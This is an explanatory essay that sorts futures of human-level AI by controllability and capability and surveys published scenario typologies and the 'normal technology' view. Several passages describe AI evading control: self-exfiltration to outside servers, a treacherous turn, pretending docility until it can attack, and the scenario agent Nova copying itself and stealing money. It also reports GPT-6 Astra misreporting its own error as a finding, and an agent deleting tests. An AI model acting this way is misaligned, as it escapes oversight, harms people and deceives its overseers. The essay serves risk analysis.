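# Possible outcomes of human-level AI, sorted by controllability and capability

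## What human-level, capable and controllable mean

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do most of the cognitive work people do, about as well as a capable person. Many writers call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Superintelligence is AI whose abilities far exceed those of the best humans in nearly every field. The physicist Aguirre, who argues against building AGI in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), notes that the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all set out to build it. People who study the subject disagree widely about what would follow. Some expect humans to keep directing the machines, while others expect an AI takeover, a balance of power among many AI systems, or a peaceful world where there is little need for people.

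Much of the disagreement is about controllability and capability. Controllability is how far people can direct, correct, restrict or stop an AI system, whatever its own goals. Capability is what a system, or a population of systems, can bring about when it tries. A chatbot that ignores its instructions is a nuisance, but the same failure is far more serious in a system that can do more work than a whole country.

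### Human-level by which measure

Aguirre objects to treating "human-level" as a single threshold, because nobody has settled which humans set the level, at which tasks, or what to make of abilities that are already superhuman. He instead defines AGI as a system that combines autonomy (acting without supervision), generality (breadth and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks), all at or above the level of top human performers. A chess program is intelligent only in one narrow field, and a system that can discuss anything may still need a person to check each step. Because his definition requires top human performance, a system could match a capable person and still not be AGI in his sense.

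A single threshold for human-level AI fits the systems of late 2026 badly. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, co-founder Greg Brockman said AGI had arrived, according to the newsletter Latent Space. The model had just scored 97.6% on the hardest version of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. On a test of ordinary freelance work, it did an acceptable job about one time in five.

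That test is the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which consists of 240 projects that professionals had already completed, most of them through freelance platforms. The projects include product designs, architectural plans, animations, data analysis and small games. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the client's brief and input files and has to return finished work. Three human evaluators compare the result with the professional's version and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The main measure, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the human's.

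In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. By July 2026 the top rate was 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Four months later, Anthropic's page *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for the new model, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Some of the rise up to July came from better equipment, since the testers had begun to give the models a full desktop with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. This makes it harder to tell how much the models themselves improved, but it matters less for capability, which concerns what the models and their equipment can do together.

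At a rate of 41.3%, clients would still reject nearly six projects in ten. Mazeika and colleagues also excluded from the index physical work, work that involves talking to the client, such as tutoring, and work done in teams, such as project management. They point out that an agent scoring 100% might still do worse than people at the kinds of remote work they did not test.

The Center for AI Safety found that AI agents were no less successful at jobs that take humans longer. The models it tested in mid-2026 could not transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled professional can do quickly, or playtest a real-time game. Yet they took minutes to do coding and digital art that would take a person hours. How hard a task is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is for these systems, so human level is not a single point on one scale of ability.

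Results on office work are similar. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested the leading models on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, and graded them by the standard for an employee. The two best models met 65% of the requirements on average, and did better at well-defined tasks such as coding than at tasks that required judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of other models' output too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. A follow-up in November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models, including the two newest, met the employee standard. The writer Ethan Mollick has called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz,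 2026).

Human-level AI is a broad zone. By late 2026 the leading systems were past it in some areas and short of it in others, so "jagged" is probably the right word for their abilities. A system can matter before it matches people at everything. A program that could break into any bank would be dangerous even if it couldn't transcribe a tune.

### Why numbers and speed count as capability

Comparing one model with one person leaves out that models can be copied. Training a human expert takes decades and yields one expert, but once a company has trained a model, it can run as many copies as it has chips for, 24 hours a day.

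A full-time employee works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week. A million copies of a model that is only as good as a capable person, working at a human pace without breaks, would therefore work as many hours as about 4.2 million employees. If each copy ran two and a half times as fast, they would do the work of about 10.5 million. Together, the copies could staff several of the world's largest companies, and a company can do things that none of its employees could do alone.

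The figures are invented, but AI models can already run at higher speeds and coordinate in large groups. Anthropic offers a mode of Fable 5.2 that runs up to two and a half times faster than the standard one, at double the price. It also reports that in its own tests the model coordinated more than a thousand subagents, which are helpers that each do part of a job for a lead model. Aguirre expects superintelligent systems to run hundreds of times faster than people and to form groups larger and more effective than any human organisation, so that they could supplant companies and even nations.

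Two findings from the Center for AI Safety bear on how much it helps to run more copies of a model. Its testers paired each working agent with a second agent that inspected the output as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. Results improved, which suggests that several well-organized agents can do what one cannot. The testers also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge. The judge reported a 17.9% success rate for GPT-5.5, while the human evaluators had found 6.25%. Like the working agents, the judge was weak at operating professional software, and it passed faults that a person opening the file would have caught. Adding copies of a model increases how much work it can do, but every copy has the same gaps in its training.

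### Four ways to obey an order

One system controls another if it can influence the other so as to reach the states it wants, according to the definition in *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey of proofs about what AI cannot do.

The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI offers a more practical test for AI systems. It describes loss of control as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, 2025).

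However, directing a system can mean different things. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) distinguishes four kinds of control and illustrates them all with the same order, in which a passenger tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!"

Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of the highway. Under implicit control, it applies some common sense and pulls onto the shoulder as soon as it is safe. Under aligned control, it uses a model of the passenger to infer that she probably wants a restroom, and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it stops at the gym without waiting for an order, because it calculates that a workout would do her good.

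With each step the passenger has to spell out less and the machine decides more. Explicit control gives her the most say and the least protection from her own badly phrased requests. It also can't be complete, because no system can fully comply with the order "Disobey me". Under delegated control the passenger hardly controls the machine at all, and Yampolskiy writes that the AI is in control. One machine can combine these kinds, as when a car uses explicit control for its emergency button and implicit control for spoken requests.

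It also matters who has control. A passenger, a manufacturer and a government may all want to steer the same car, and any of them can lose that ability while another keeps it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) includes this in its definition, under which being in control means being able to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control in this sense comes in degrees and at different levels. In the paper's example, a farmer who has a splendid harvest but cannot cook still goes hungry. So people might command their machines perfectly and still not get what they want. They might also lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI severely disrupts the systems they depend on.

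### Control without alignment, and the reverse

Alignment is the match between an AI system's goals and those of the people it should serve. Yampolskiy's label "aligned control" is easily confused with alignment, so *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) renames it "intention-based control". Yampolskiy describes two families of safety measures that correspond roughly to control and alignment. Capability control limits what a system can do, through restricted environments, off switches and tripwires, while motivational control is meant to shape its goals.

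An AI system can be misaligned and still controllable. For example, training might leave a coding agent with the goal of making tests pass, by deleting them if necessary, when its operator wants working software. The operator still controls the agent if it runs on a sealed machine, a reviewer must approve every change, and the operator can halt it at any moment.

A system can be aligned with people's interests without being under their control. Suppose an automated system runs a city's water supply and has the goal of clean water for everyone. Its designers let it refuse any instruction that it calculates would do harm, and they gave it no off switch. The residents get good water, but if they vote to stop adding fluoride, they can't make the system comply.

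Uuk and colleagues would disagree with the second example. They hold that a perfectly aligned system remains controllable, and that whether a misaligned one does depends on the safeguards around it. The dispute is largely about what "alignment" includes. Alignment brings control if it includes a robust willingness to accept correction, but not if it means only wanting good things for people. Keeping the two terms separate lets us ask what happens when a system's goals turn out to be slightly wrong, which is when the ability to correct it matters most. Neither property guarantees a good result, because people with full control over a machine can still give it terrible orders.

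### Active and passive loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, distinguishes between active and passive loss of control of AI. In active loss of control, as Uuk and colleagues summarise it, AI systems behave in ways that circumvent or oppose human oversight. For example, an agent might copy itself to an outside server, where its operators cannot switch it off. Such behaviour may be designed, or it may emerge without anyone intending it.

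Passive loss of control can happen without any resistance from the machine. People delegate important decisions because they trust the system or because their competitors are delegating too, and the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to check usefully. Suppose a bank lets a model approve its loans. The loan officers retire, the bank hires no successors, and ten years later no one there can review the decisions in time to matter. The bank can still switch the model off, but it would have to close if it did. Some writers use the term "gradual disempowerment" for something close to this happening across a whole society.

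Authors differ on how bad a situation must be to count as loss of control. The 2026 edition of the safety report, which *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes, restricts the term to situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or ...". A runaway program that an engineer shuts down the same afternoon would not qualify. Chin and colleagues use the term far more broadly, and argue that people can lose some degree of control to AI well below superintelligence. Uuk and colleagues describe a scale that covers both uses. It runs from "deviation", which is mild and easily reversed, through "bounded" loss of control, which is severe but reversible, to "strict" loss of control, which is severe and lasting.

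Conflict is a struggle that destroys part of what the sides are fighting over. People who lose their place in society through conflict lose it to an opponent who wanted something they had. People can also lose their place without an opponent, through obsolescence, which happens when the economy, the state and other institutions stop needing their work or consent.

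## How published typologies sort the outcomes

Controllability and capability sort the outcomes into a two-by-two grid. Controllability is whether people can reliably direct, correct and stop AI systems, and capability is whether those systems are near human level or far above it.

| | Near human level | Far above human level |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled | A huge, cheap workforce that people can direct and stop | A superintelligence that takes orders |
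| Uncontrolled | Systems that people cannot reliably stop but could still fight | Systems whose goals decide what happens to people |

In the controlled, near-human cell, companies and governments choose what AI systems work on, catch most serious faults and shut down systems that misbehave. People still commit crimes and start wars, often with AI's help. Life looks like today's, but with far more work automated.

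Controlled superintelligence leaves the same people in charge but gives them much more power. A government could use it to develop a cure for cancer, or to build an army that no other country could resist. Its officials could not check such work without help from other AI, so their control would depend on tools they only partly understood.

In the uncontrolled, near-human cell, AI systems evade or refuse correction, or people depend on them too heavily to switch them off. The systems still can't dictate what happens, because people run power stations, chip factories and armies, and each side can hurt the other. Once uncontrolled AI is far above human level, people lose that leverage, and their survival depends on the AI's goals. They may live very well, since an uncontrolled system is not necessarily hostile.

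The columns concern what AI systems can do together, so human-level systems numerous enough to defeat every army on Earth would belong on the right.

### Sorting by how people fare

*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises twelve possible futures that the physicist Max Tegmark described in his book *Life 3.0*. Seven belong in the cell for uncontrolled AI far above human level. In one, AI gets rid of people by a method they don't understand. In three others, it keeps some people like zoo animals, rules as a dictator whom most people welcome, or watches over people so discreetly that many doubt it exists. In the last three, it replaces people so gracefully that they see it as a worthy descendant, blocks any rival superintelligence but otherwise interferes as little as it can, or lives alongside people under a system of property rights.

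"Enslaved God" is the only future in which people control a superintelligence, which they can use for good or ill. "Egalitarian Utopia", a society of humans, cyborgs and uploads (minds copied into software), fits best near human level, though it is unclear who controls whom. The other three futures fall outside the grid because nobody builds superintelligence. In one, a surveillance state bans the research; in another, people go back to living like the Amish; in the third, people wipe themselves out first.

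Tegmark sorts futures mainly by who rules and how they treat people. Seven of his futures fall in one cell and hardly any fall in the near-human column, so his list is more useful for thinking about the distant future than about the next few years.

*Five Worlds of AI* (2023), by the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak, first sorts possible futures by whether AI progress stalls. It then divides those in which progress continues by whether civilisation carries on in a form we would recognise, and whether the result is good or bad.

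If AI stops progressing, the result is "AI-Fizzle", in which AI ends up like nuclear power, useful but disappointing. If AI keeps progressing and civilisation continues, AI brings a revolution on the scale of the industrial one. It does far more good than harm in "Futurama", and far more harm than good in "AI-Dystopia". If civilisation does not continue, AI improves itself without human help until it resembles an alien species. In "Singularia" it treats people as a benevolent god would. In "Paperclipalypse" it wipes them out, on purpose or as a by-product of something else.

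Futurama and AI-Dystopia share the controlled, near-human cell, because AI systems in both are still tools, though superhuman in some fields. Singularia and Paperclipalypse share the uncontrolled, far-above-human cell. The other two cells are empty, which suggests that people keep control of AI until it is far more capable than they are, and then lose it. That may be right, but a sorting scheme should not assume in advance how control and capability are related. Aaronson and Barak did choose extreme cases on purpose, though, and they allow that the world could end up in a mixture or move from one case to another.

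Singularia and Paperclipalypse differ in the AI's goals. In the post's comments, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the idea that doom requires one strange, all-consuming goal such as making paperclips. He argued that an AI with thousands of desires might easily satisfy 90% of them and still use up all the nearby galaxies on the rest. Barak replied that humans have learned to conserve species and resources, partly because they can't foresee what they will need. He expects the future to be uncertain enough that even a very intelligent AI would do the same.

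Aaronson's later essay *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI* considers AI that is as far above us as we are above chimpanzees, but never treats us as we have treated chimpanzees. Such AI might have no tendency to do so, or people might have worked out how to prevent it. The same peaceful future could therefore belong in either the controlled or the uncontrolled row, because prevention is a form of control, while AI that merely lacks the tendency could be harmless without being controlled.

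### Sorting by how powerful AI has become

Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, cover some of the cases between these extremes. They describe several dozen ways in which AI could cause human extinction or the end of civilisation, and sort them by the AI's power and by whose actions cause the disaster. The levels of power are narrow AI, which is good at one kind of task; young AI, which is above most humans but short of superintelligence; and mature AI, which has already taken over the Earth. They expect power to grow with time, so the level indicates roughly how long people have to prepare. Knowing who would cause a disaster helps people decide whether to watch scientists, states, society as a whole or the AI itself.

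Their successive stages of young AI fall in different cells of the grid. An AI starts to improve itself, probably with its makers' help, and then rebels at the "treacherous turn". A "jailed" AI has turned against its makers but has not escaped, so it is still controlled. A "hidden" AI has escaped onto the internet but cannot yet take over the world, so it belongs in the uncontrolled, near-human cell.

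Turchin and Denkenberger expect the danger to peak between the arrival of the first self-improving AI and the time when an AI, or a group of them, gains global power. They based their dates on a 2017 survey in which human-level AI had an even chance of arriving by 2061. As of late 2026, that date looks much too late, so people probably have less time to prepare than the classification implies.

### Sorting by what saves people

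*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) sorts the ways humanity might survive AI. It starts from an argument for doom with two premises: AI will become extremely powerful, and extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and each can fail in two main ways.

In a technical plateau, scientists never work out how to build AI powerful enough to threaten humanity. The money and talent now going into AI make a plateau less likely, as does the use of AI to improve AI. Even if progress stopped short of superintelligence, millions of human-level systems could be dangerous together.

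In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. A ban is hard to achieve because each developer gains by continuing, while everyone shares the risk. Cappelen and colleagues think a serious accident could prompt a ban, but small accidents may not frighten people enough, and very large ones are less likely.

In the alignment story, AI becomes extremely powerful but has no goal that leads it to destroy people. Indifference to people would be enough, for example if the AI cared only about obscure mathematics or flew off into space. But if it left, companies would go back to building AI they could use, so this lucky outcome might not last.

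In the oversight story, people detect dangerous systems and disable them. This has to keep working for thousands of years. Even if the chance of a fatal failure were only one in a thousand each year, people would have about a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years.

Cappelen and colleagues sort outcomes by the reason people survive. Oversight belongs in the controlled row of the grid, and alignment mostly in the uncontrolled one. In the plateaus, AI stops advancing before it can destroy humanity, so they cover everything from today's systems to fairly tame human-level AI. The standard for survival is low. Political control by AI does not count as doom if people keep a good deal of freedom in their own lives, so Tegmark's benevolent dictator might well count as survival.

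### How four chances of survival combine

To estimate the chance of doom, Cappelen and colleagues compare the four survival stories to biased coins flipped in order. Humanity survives if any coin lands heads and is destroyed if all four land tails. Each coin's chance of heads is the chance that its story comes true given that the earlier ones have failed. The chance of destruction is the four chances of tails multiplied together.

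A "moderate optimist" gives each story a 50% chance, so the chance of destruction is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. An "alignment fan" has more faith in alignment than in the plateaus and gets 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 21.6%. The table gives the paper's five examples, and its last column recalculates the results from the same figures, assuming that the layers of safety tend to fail together.

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction | If the layers fail together |
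|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% | 10% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% | 50% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% | 50% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.88% | 70% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.61% | 90% |

The pessimist's estimate of the chance of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although their estimates for each story differ only ninefold. For someone who gives each story between 5% and 25%, the paper puts the chance of destruction between roughly 24% and 81%, but the lower figure should be about 32% (0.75⁴).

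Cappelen and colleagues conclude that a risk of at least 5% is hard to avoid. Even someone who is 80% sure of a plateau must give alignment and oversight a combined 75% chance of success to bring the risk down to 5%.

Multiplying works only if each figure already takes the earlier failures into account. It is much easier to judge each layer on its own, but then the result depends heavily on whether the layers fail together. Suppose each of the moderate optimist's layers, judged alone, has a 50% chance of holding. The chance of destruction is 6.25% if the failures are independent, but 50% if whatever breaks one layer breaks them all. When layers that fail together differ in reliability, the chance of destruction equals the chance that the most reliable one fails, which is 50% for the alignment fan and 70% for the cultural plateau fan. The strong optimist sees the largest relative increase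 in risk, a thousandfold rise from 0.01% to 10%.

The actual chance is probably somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a common cause that defeats all four layers, and that otherwise they fail independently. For each layer still to fail half the time overall, it must fail 37.5% of the time when the common cause is absent. The chance that all four fail is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375⁴, or about 22%, more than three times what it would be if the layers were fully independent.

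A race between AI companies could weaken several protections at once. It brings in money for research that might break through a technical barrier, makes a ban harder to agree on, and gives developers a reason to trade some control for more power. Cappelen and colleagues also point out that an AI in conflict with people would be harder both to align and to oversee. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines the same problem within alignment research, comparing seven techniques and seven ways they can fail. If every technique had the same weaknesses, using several would be no safer than using one.

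Links between the layers can also make total failure less likely than it would be with independent layers. This happens when the failure of one layer makes another more likely to hold. In one story in *AI Survival Stories*, a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody bans the research, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the same safeguards and destroys humanity. If the safeguards had failed in 2030, the loss of the city might have led to a ban.

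### Similar risks from different worlds

The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, give control a branch of its own. Their decision tree starts with p₁, the probability that transformative AI arrives within a chosen period. Such AI can do every economically valuable task better than people. If it arrives, p₂ is the probability that it takes over the most important decisions. If it takes over, p₃ is the probability that its goals are misaligned from the start. If they are aligned at first, p₄ is the probability that the AI is not corrigible, meaning that its goals will not adapt when circumstances change or mistakes come to light. The probability of doom, which here means extinction or permanent disempowerment, is then:

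p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

p₂ covers passive as well as active loss of control, because a takeover in this sense does not require a revolt. Growiec and Prettner also think the greatest benefits require a takeover, because slow human decisions would hold back an otherwise automated economy. In the branch where people stay in charge, growth speeds up but does not explode.

Very different expectations about AI can give similar values of p(doom). Someone who sets all four probabilities at 0.5, and so thinks transformative AI may well never arrive, gets 0.125 + 0.0625, or about 19%. Someone who is sure it will arrive, and sets p₂ and p₃ at 0.3 and p₄ at 0.5, gets 0.09 + 0.105, or about 20%, while giving people a 70% chance of staying in charge of it. If arrival is certain, the probability of a takeover is 0.8, and the probability of each kind of failure is only 0.1, then p(doom) is about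 15%, but the most likely outcome, at 65%, is an economy run by AI for people's benefit.

Growiec and Prettner made up these branch probabilities to fit the overall estimates of well-known people, and they warn readers not to attribute the probabilities to those people. The probabilities show that p(doom) alone is a poor way to sort outcomes, since people who agree on it may expect outcomes in different rows of the grid. They are not evidence of what will happen.

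The tree probably understates the risk from AI that stays under human control. Its branches without a takeover carry no existential risk from AI, because the model leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse. If a government used obedient AI to start a catastrophic war, that would not count toward p(doom).

### Sorting by how AI develops

*The future of AI* (2025), from the Centre for Future Generations, presents five scenarios to help policymakers plan. The scenarios vary by whether AI improves quickly through automated research or gradually, and by whether one developer dominates or many compete. In "Plateau", AI reaches technical limits. In "Big AI", a few American companies take over the market. In "Diplomacy", governments cooperate after a frightening incident. In "Arms race", the United States and China compete for military advantage. In "Take-off", AI improves itself until people can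 no longer oversee it.

CFG covers control through the nine yes-or-no conditions from which it built the scenarios, rather than through either variable. The conditions include whether anyone knows how to align AI whose work people can no longer judge, whether one developer is at least a year ahead, and whether many countries have agreed to restrict dangerous models. They allow 512 combinations. CFG discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest, and chose not to say how likely each scenario was.

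Every scenario has two endings, which can be very different. Take-off ends either in abundance, with machines playing a leading part in government, or with the discovery that the machines were only pretending to serve people. In Plateau, progress has stalled by late 2026 and models still make basic reasoning errors, but by then real models had solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems. A technical plateau is still possible, but it would start from a much higher level.

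In Diplomacy, a single world can move through three of the grid's four cells. An AI agent called Nova, told to make fast profits for a user, copies itself to rented servers. The copies collect about $140,000, mainly through phishing and thefts from crypto wallets, before the company and US Cyber Command shut them down. AI near human level is briefly uncontrolled, until people regain control. In one of the endings, researchers learn to detect deception and people keep control as AI becomes superhuman.

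### What a place on the grid leaves open

Two axes are crude, and the factors they omit can decide whether an outcome is good. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining the Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, replaced the usual four-quadrant chart with 14 dimensions, such as the speed of change, competition between developers and corporate safety standards. Together the dimensions have 47 possible conditions, which gives 15,116,544 combinations. That is too many to consider one at a time, so some simplification is unavoidable.

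Two endings of Big AI show how much it matters who controls AI. In both, AI is near human level and under human control. In one, the American companies still operating in Europe threaten to withdraw unless the EU weakens its rules, and Europe has nothing to replace them with, which leaves most Europeans with very little say over AI. In the other, a European company has built a competitive model, so the EU can resist.

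The number of AI systems also matters, but a single uncontrolled superintelligence would be in the same cell as several locked in a stalemate. Cappelen and colleagues mention such a stalemate as a possible, though fragile, way for people to survive. Turchin and Denkenberger list a cold war between two AIs among their catastrophes. Growiec and Prettner expect one system to pull ahead eventually, and think a lasting balance of power would be bad for people anyway.

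The grid also doesn't show how well people live. Futurama and AI-Dystopia rest on similar technical assumptions, and people use AI as a tool in both. In Futurama it reduces poverty and gives more people access to food, healthcare and education. In AI-Dystopia it extends surveillance, destroys jobs and enriches a tiny elite. Control makes the dystopia worse in one respect. Human soldiers and officials can refuse or subvert an order, which Aaronson and Barak describe as a central protection against oppression, and replacing them with obedient AI removes it. They add that people might disagree about whether a given future is Futurama or AI-Dystopia, much as they disagree about whether modern capitalism has been a success.

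People might also be mistaken about which cell they are in. In Paperclipalypse, AI that is not yet ready to attack may pretend to be a docile tool, and until it stopped pretending, the world would look just like Futurama.

The grid also assumes a clear line between people and machines. In the comments on the five worlds, the physicist John Preskill asked which one covered a future where everyone becomes a cyborg. Aaronson answered that it was probably part of Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending on whether you think being a cyborg would be heaven, hell or neither.

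### Where conflict and obsolescence fit

Strategic conflict between people and AI matters most in the uncontrolled, near-human cell, because it requires two sides that make their own decisions and can hurt each other. Controlled AI may fight, but it fights for whoever controls it. In "Hot war", one ending of CFG's Arms race, drone swarms sink aircraft carriers within hours and AI systems make many of the military decisions, but the war is between the United States and China.

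People would pose little threat to uncontrolled AI far above human level, so any struggle would probably be short. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that if people posed no threat at all, an AI that left them alone would lose only the resources they used. It might still destroy them for those resources, but it would not need to strike first in self-defence. Several such systems could fight one another, with people as bystanders.

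Near human level, neither people nor the AI can be sure of winning a conflict. People may want to switch the AI off before it grows stronger, and the AI may want to act before they do. This is why Turchin and Denkenberger describe young AI as having to fight for its survival. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that even human-level AIs could end up in destructive competition with people if millions of them controlled weapons systems and large parts of the economy. War would harm both sides, so there may be a settlement that both prefer, and models of bargaining are most useful at this level of capability.

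Obsolescence can happen in any cell if AI can do the work better or more cheaply than people. Growiec and Prettner argue that once machines can do all the essential cognitive work, people will find jobs only while they can compete on price, and that eventually they won't be able to. This argument doesn't depend on whether people control the machines.

AI-Dystopia, in which many people lose their jobs, falls in the controlled, near-human cell. In the Diplomacy ending where people control superhuman AI, governments stop trying to retrain workers and redistribute wealth instead. People have more leisure and better healthcare, but their income depends on political decisions. Gradual disempowerment could therefore begin while people still had full control of every machine. Turchin and Denkenberger list the replacement of humans by robots as a danger of human-level AI, and attribute it to the interaction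 of many agents, so no single system has to rebel. Tegmark's benevolent dictator, an AI far above human level, runs society without needing people's help, though most of them are content.

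## The view that people will stay in control of capable AI

Some experts expect people to stay in control of AI even when it can do most human work. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found two clusters of opinion, that AI is a controllable tool and that it is an uncontrollable agent. Of all respondents, 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and 35% agreed that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly. Only about a tenth of the people Field wrote to replied, so these figures are a rough guide at best.

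The best-known case that people will stay in control comes from two computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor. They know AI safety research well, whereas the experts who worried least about catastrophe knew the least about it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable indefinitely, but argue that people can still control it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades. They exclude military AI and don't try to predict what will follow the advanced AI they describe.

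### Why capability need not bring power

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, by which they mean skill at tasks, from power, the ability to change one's environment. A model that knows how to run a bank has no power over one until somebody gives it access to the accounts. (Capability in the broader sense, everything a system can bring about, includes some of what they call power.)

On this account, people lose control in two steps. Capable AI gains power and then uses it against people's interests. Those who worry about superintelligence tend to think they can't prevent the first step, so they try to prevent the second through alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor would focus on preventing the first by limiting what AI systems can access.

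A clever enough system might act without permission. People who hold this view reply that we shouldn't compare AI with unaided people. Our brains are much the same as those of our distant ancestors, who would still find us superintelligent because of our knowledge and tools. AI is another tool, so better AI also makes people more capable. On this view, whether people stay in control depends on whether AI acting alone can far outperform people who use AI.

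Narayanan and Kapoor expect few real-world tasks to be like chess, where a human partner can hardly do better than accept the machine's moves. Where a task needs superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and stay in charge of the whole. They also made two testable predictions: AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think much of the error in forecasts comes from chance, which greater intelligence cannot remove.

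The writer Scott Alexander, who worked on the scenario *AI 2027*, objected that evolution had no reason to make humans the best possible forecasters. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they meant trained teams with good data and software. That answers the point about evolution, but it doesn't show that such teams are close to the limit of forecasting ability. An AI system also doesn't need to be a brilliant forecaster to gain power. It might gain power by breaking into computers or running thousands of copies of itself, and in a fast-moving attack a human partner could be as little help to an AI as one is to a chess program.

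### Why adoption takes time

A new AI method has no effect on the world until someone turns it into a product and people learn to use it. Organisations then have to rearrange themselves around the technology, which is the slowest stage. For example, factory owners who replaced steam engines with electric generators gained little at first. The large gains came about 40 years later, once they had redesigned their factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers.

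Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions in the tests were partly based on the doctor's diagnosis. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, in order to make decisions about them. Most used simple statistical methods that were decades old.

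Slow adoption helps people stay in control by giving them many chances to notice problems and step in. A company can withdraw a product, a regulator can refuse a licence, and a hospital can go back to its old system.

Narayanan updated the argument in July 2026 in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk at a machine-learning conference. His research group had compared models released over roughly two years and found that accuracy had risen dramatically, but reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70% accuracy might succeed every time on 70% of tasks, and a company could then assign it just those tasks. Or it might have a 30% chance of failing at any task, and would then complete ten tasks in a row only about 3% of the time. The benchmarks his group examined did not distinguish between these two cases.

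Narayanan thinks an AI agent can currently have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working where the stakes are high, and running without people. He takes seriously the possibility that AI will soon design its own successors, but he doesn't expect superintelligence to follow automatically, because many of the obstacles are outside the laboratory. For example, a new medical treatment may need 10 to 15 years of trials involving thousands of people.

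Slow adoption protects people mainly from systems that need their cooperation. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt anything. The same would be true of an AI system that had escaped its operators. Against attackers, they rely on resilience, which means improving society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Hospitals and power grid operators can use AI to find weaknesses in their software, and companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders. These defences could help against both human attackers and AI systems.

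### Control through ordinary institutions

Many discussions of control focus on two extremes: aligning AI so well that it can make safety decisions itself, or having a person approve everything it does. Narayanan and Kapoor think both have a limited role. They consider alignment too fragile to be the main defence, while a person who has to approve thousands of actions soon approves them without looking. Society already uses methods between these extremes to control other dangerous technologies, such as audits, inspections, licences, liability and limits on access. For instance, after automated trading was thought to have contributed to a sudden stock market crash in 2010, regulators introduced rules that halt trading when prices move too fast.

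Companies have often neglected safety to get ahead of their rivals. American steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies did so until regulation made them bear more of the cost of accidents. But among self-driving car companies, the safer ones have been more successful. Waymo was cautious and took the lead, Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, and Uber, which had a lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit.

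Social media is a less encouraging precedent than cars. When a car crashes, everyone can see who made it, but researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms do. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media, so ordinary institutions may work well only where harm is easy to trace.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a badly misaligned system would fail long before anyone gave it serious responsibility. If a shop robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down. This argument is persuasive for clumsy systems, but a system that behaves well until it has enough power would pass the early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that leading models have already shown some deception. They regard deception as an engineering problem, since developers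 can inspect a model's internals and use other AI to look for signs of deceit. One of the main ways this view could fail is if those methods don't work on systems much more capable than the inspectors.

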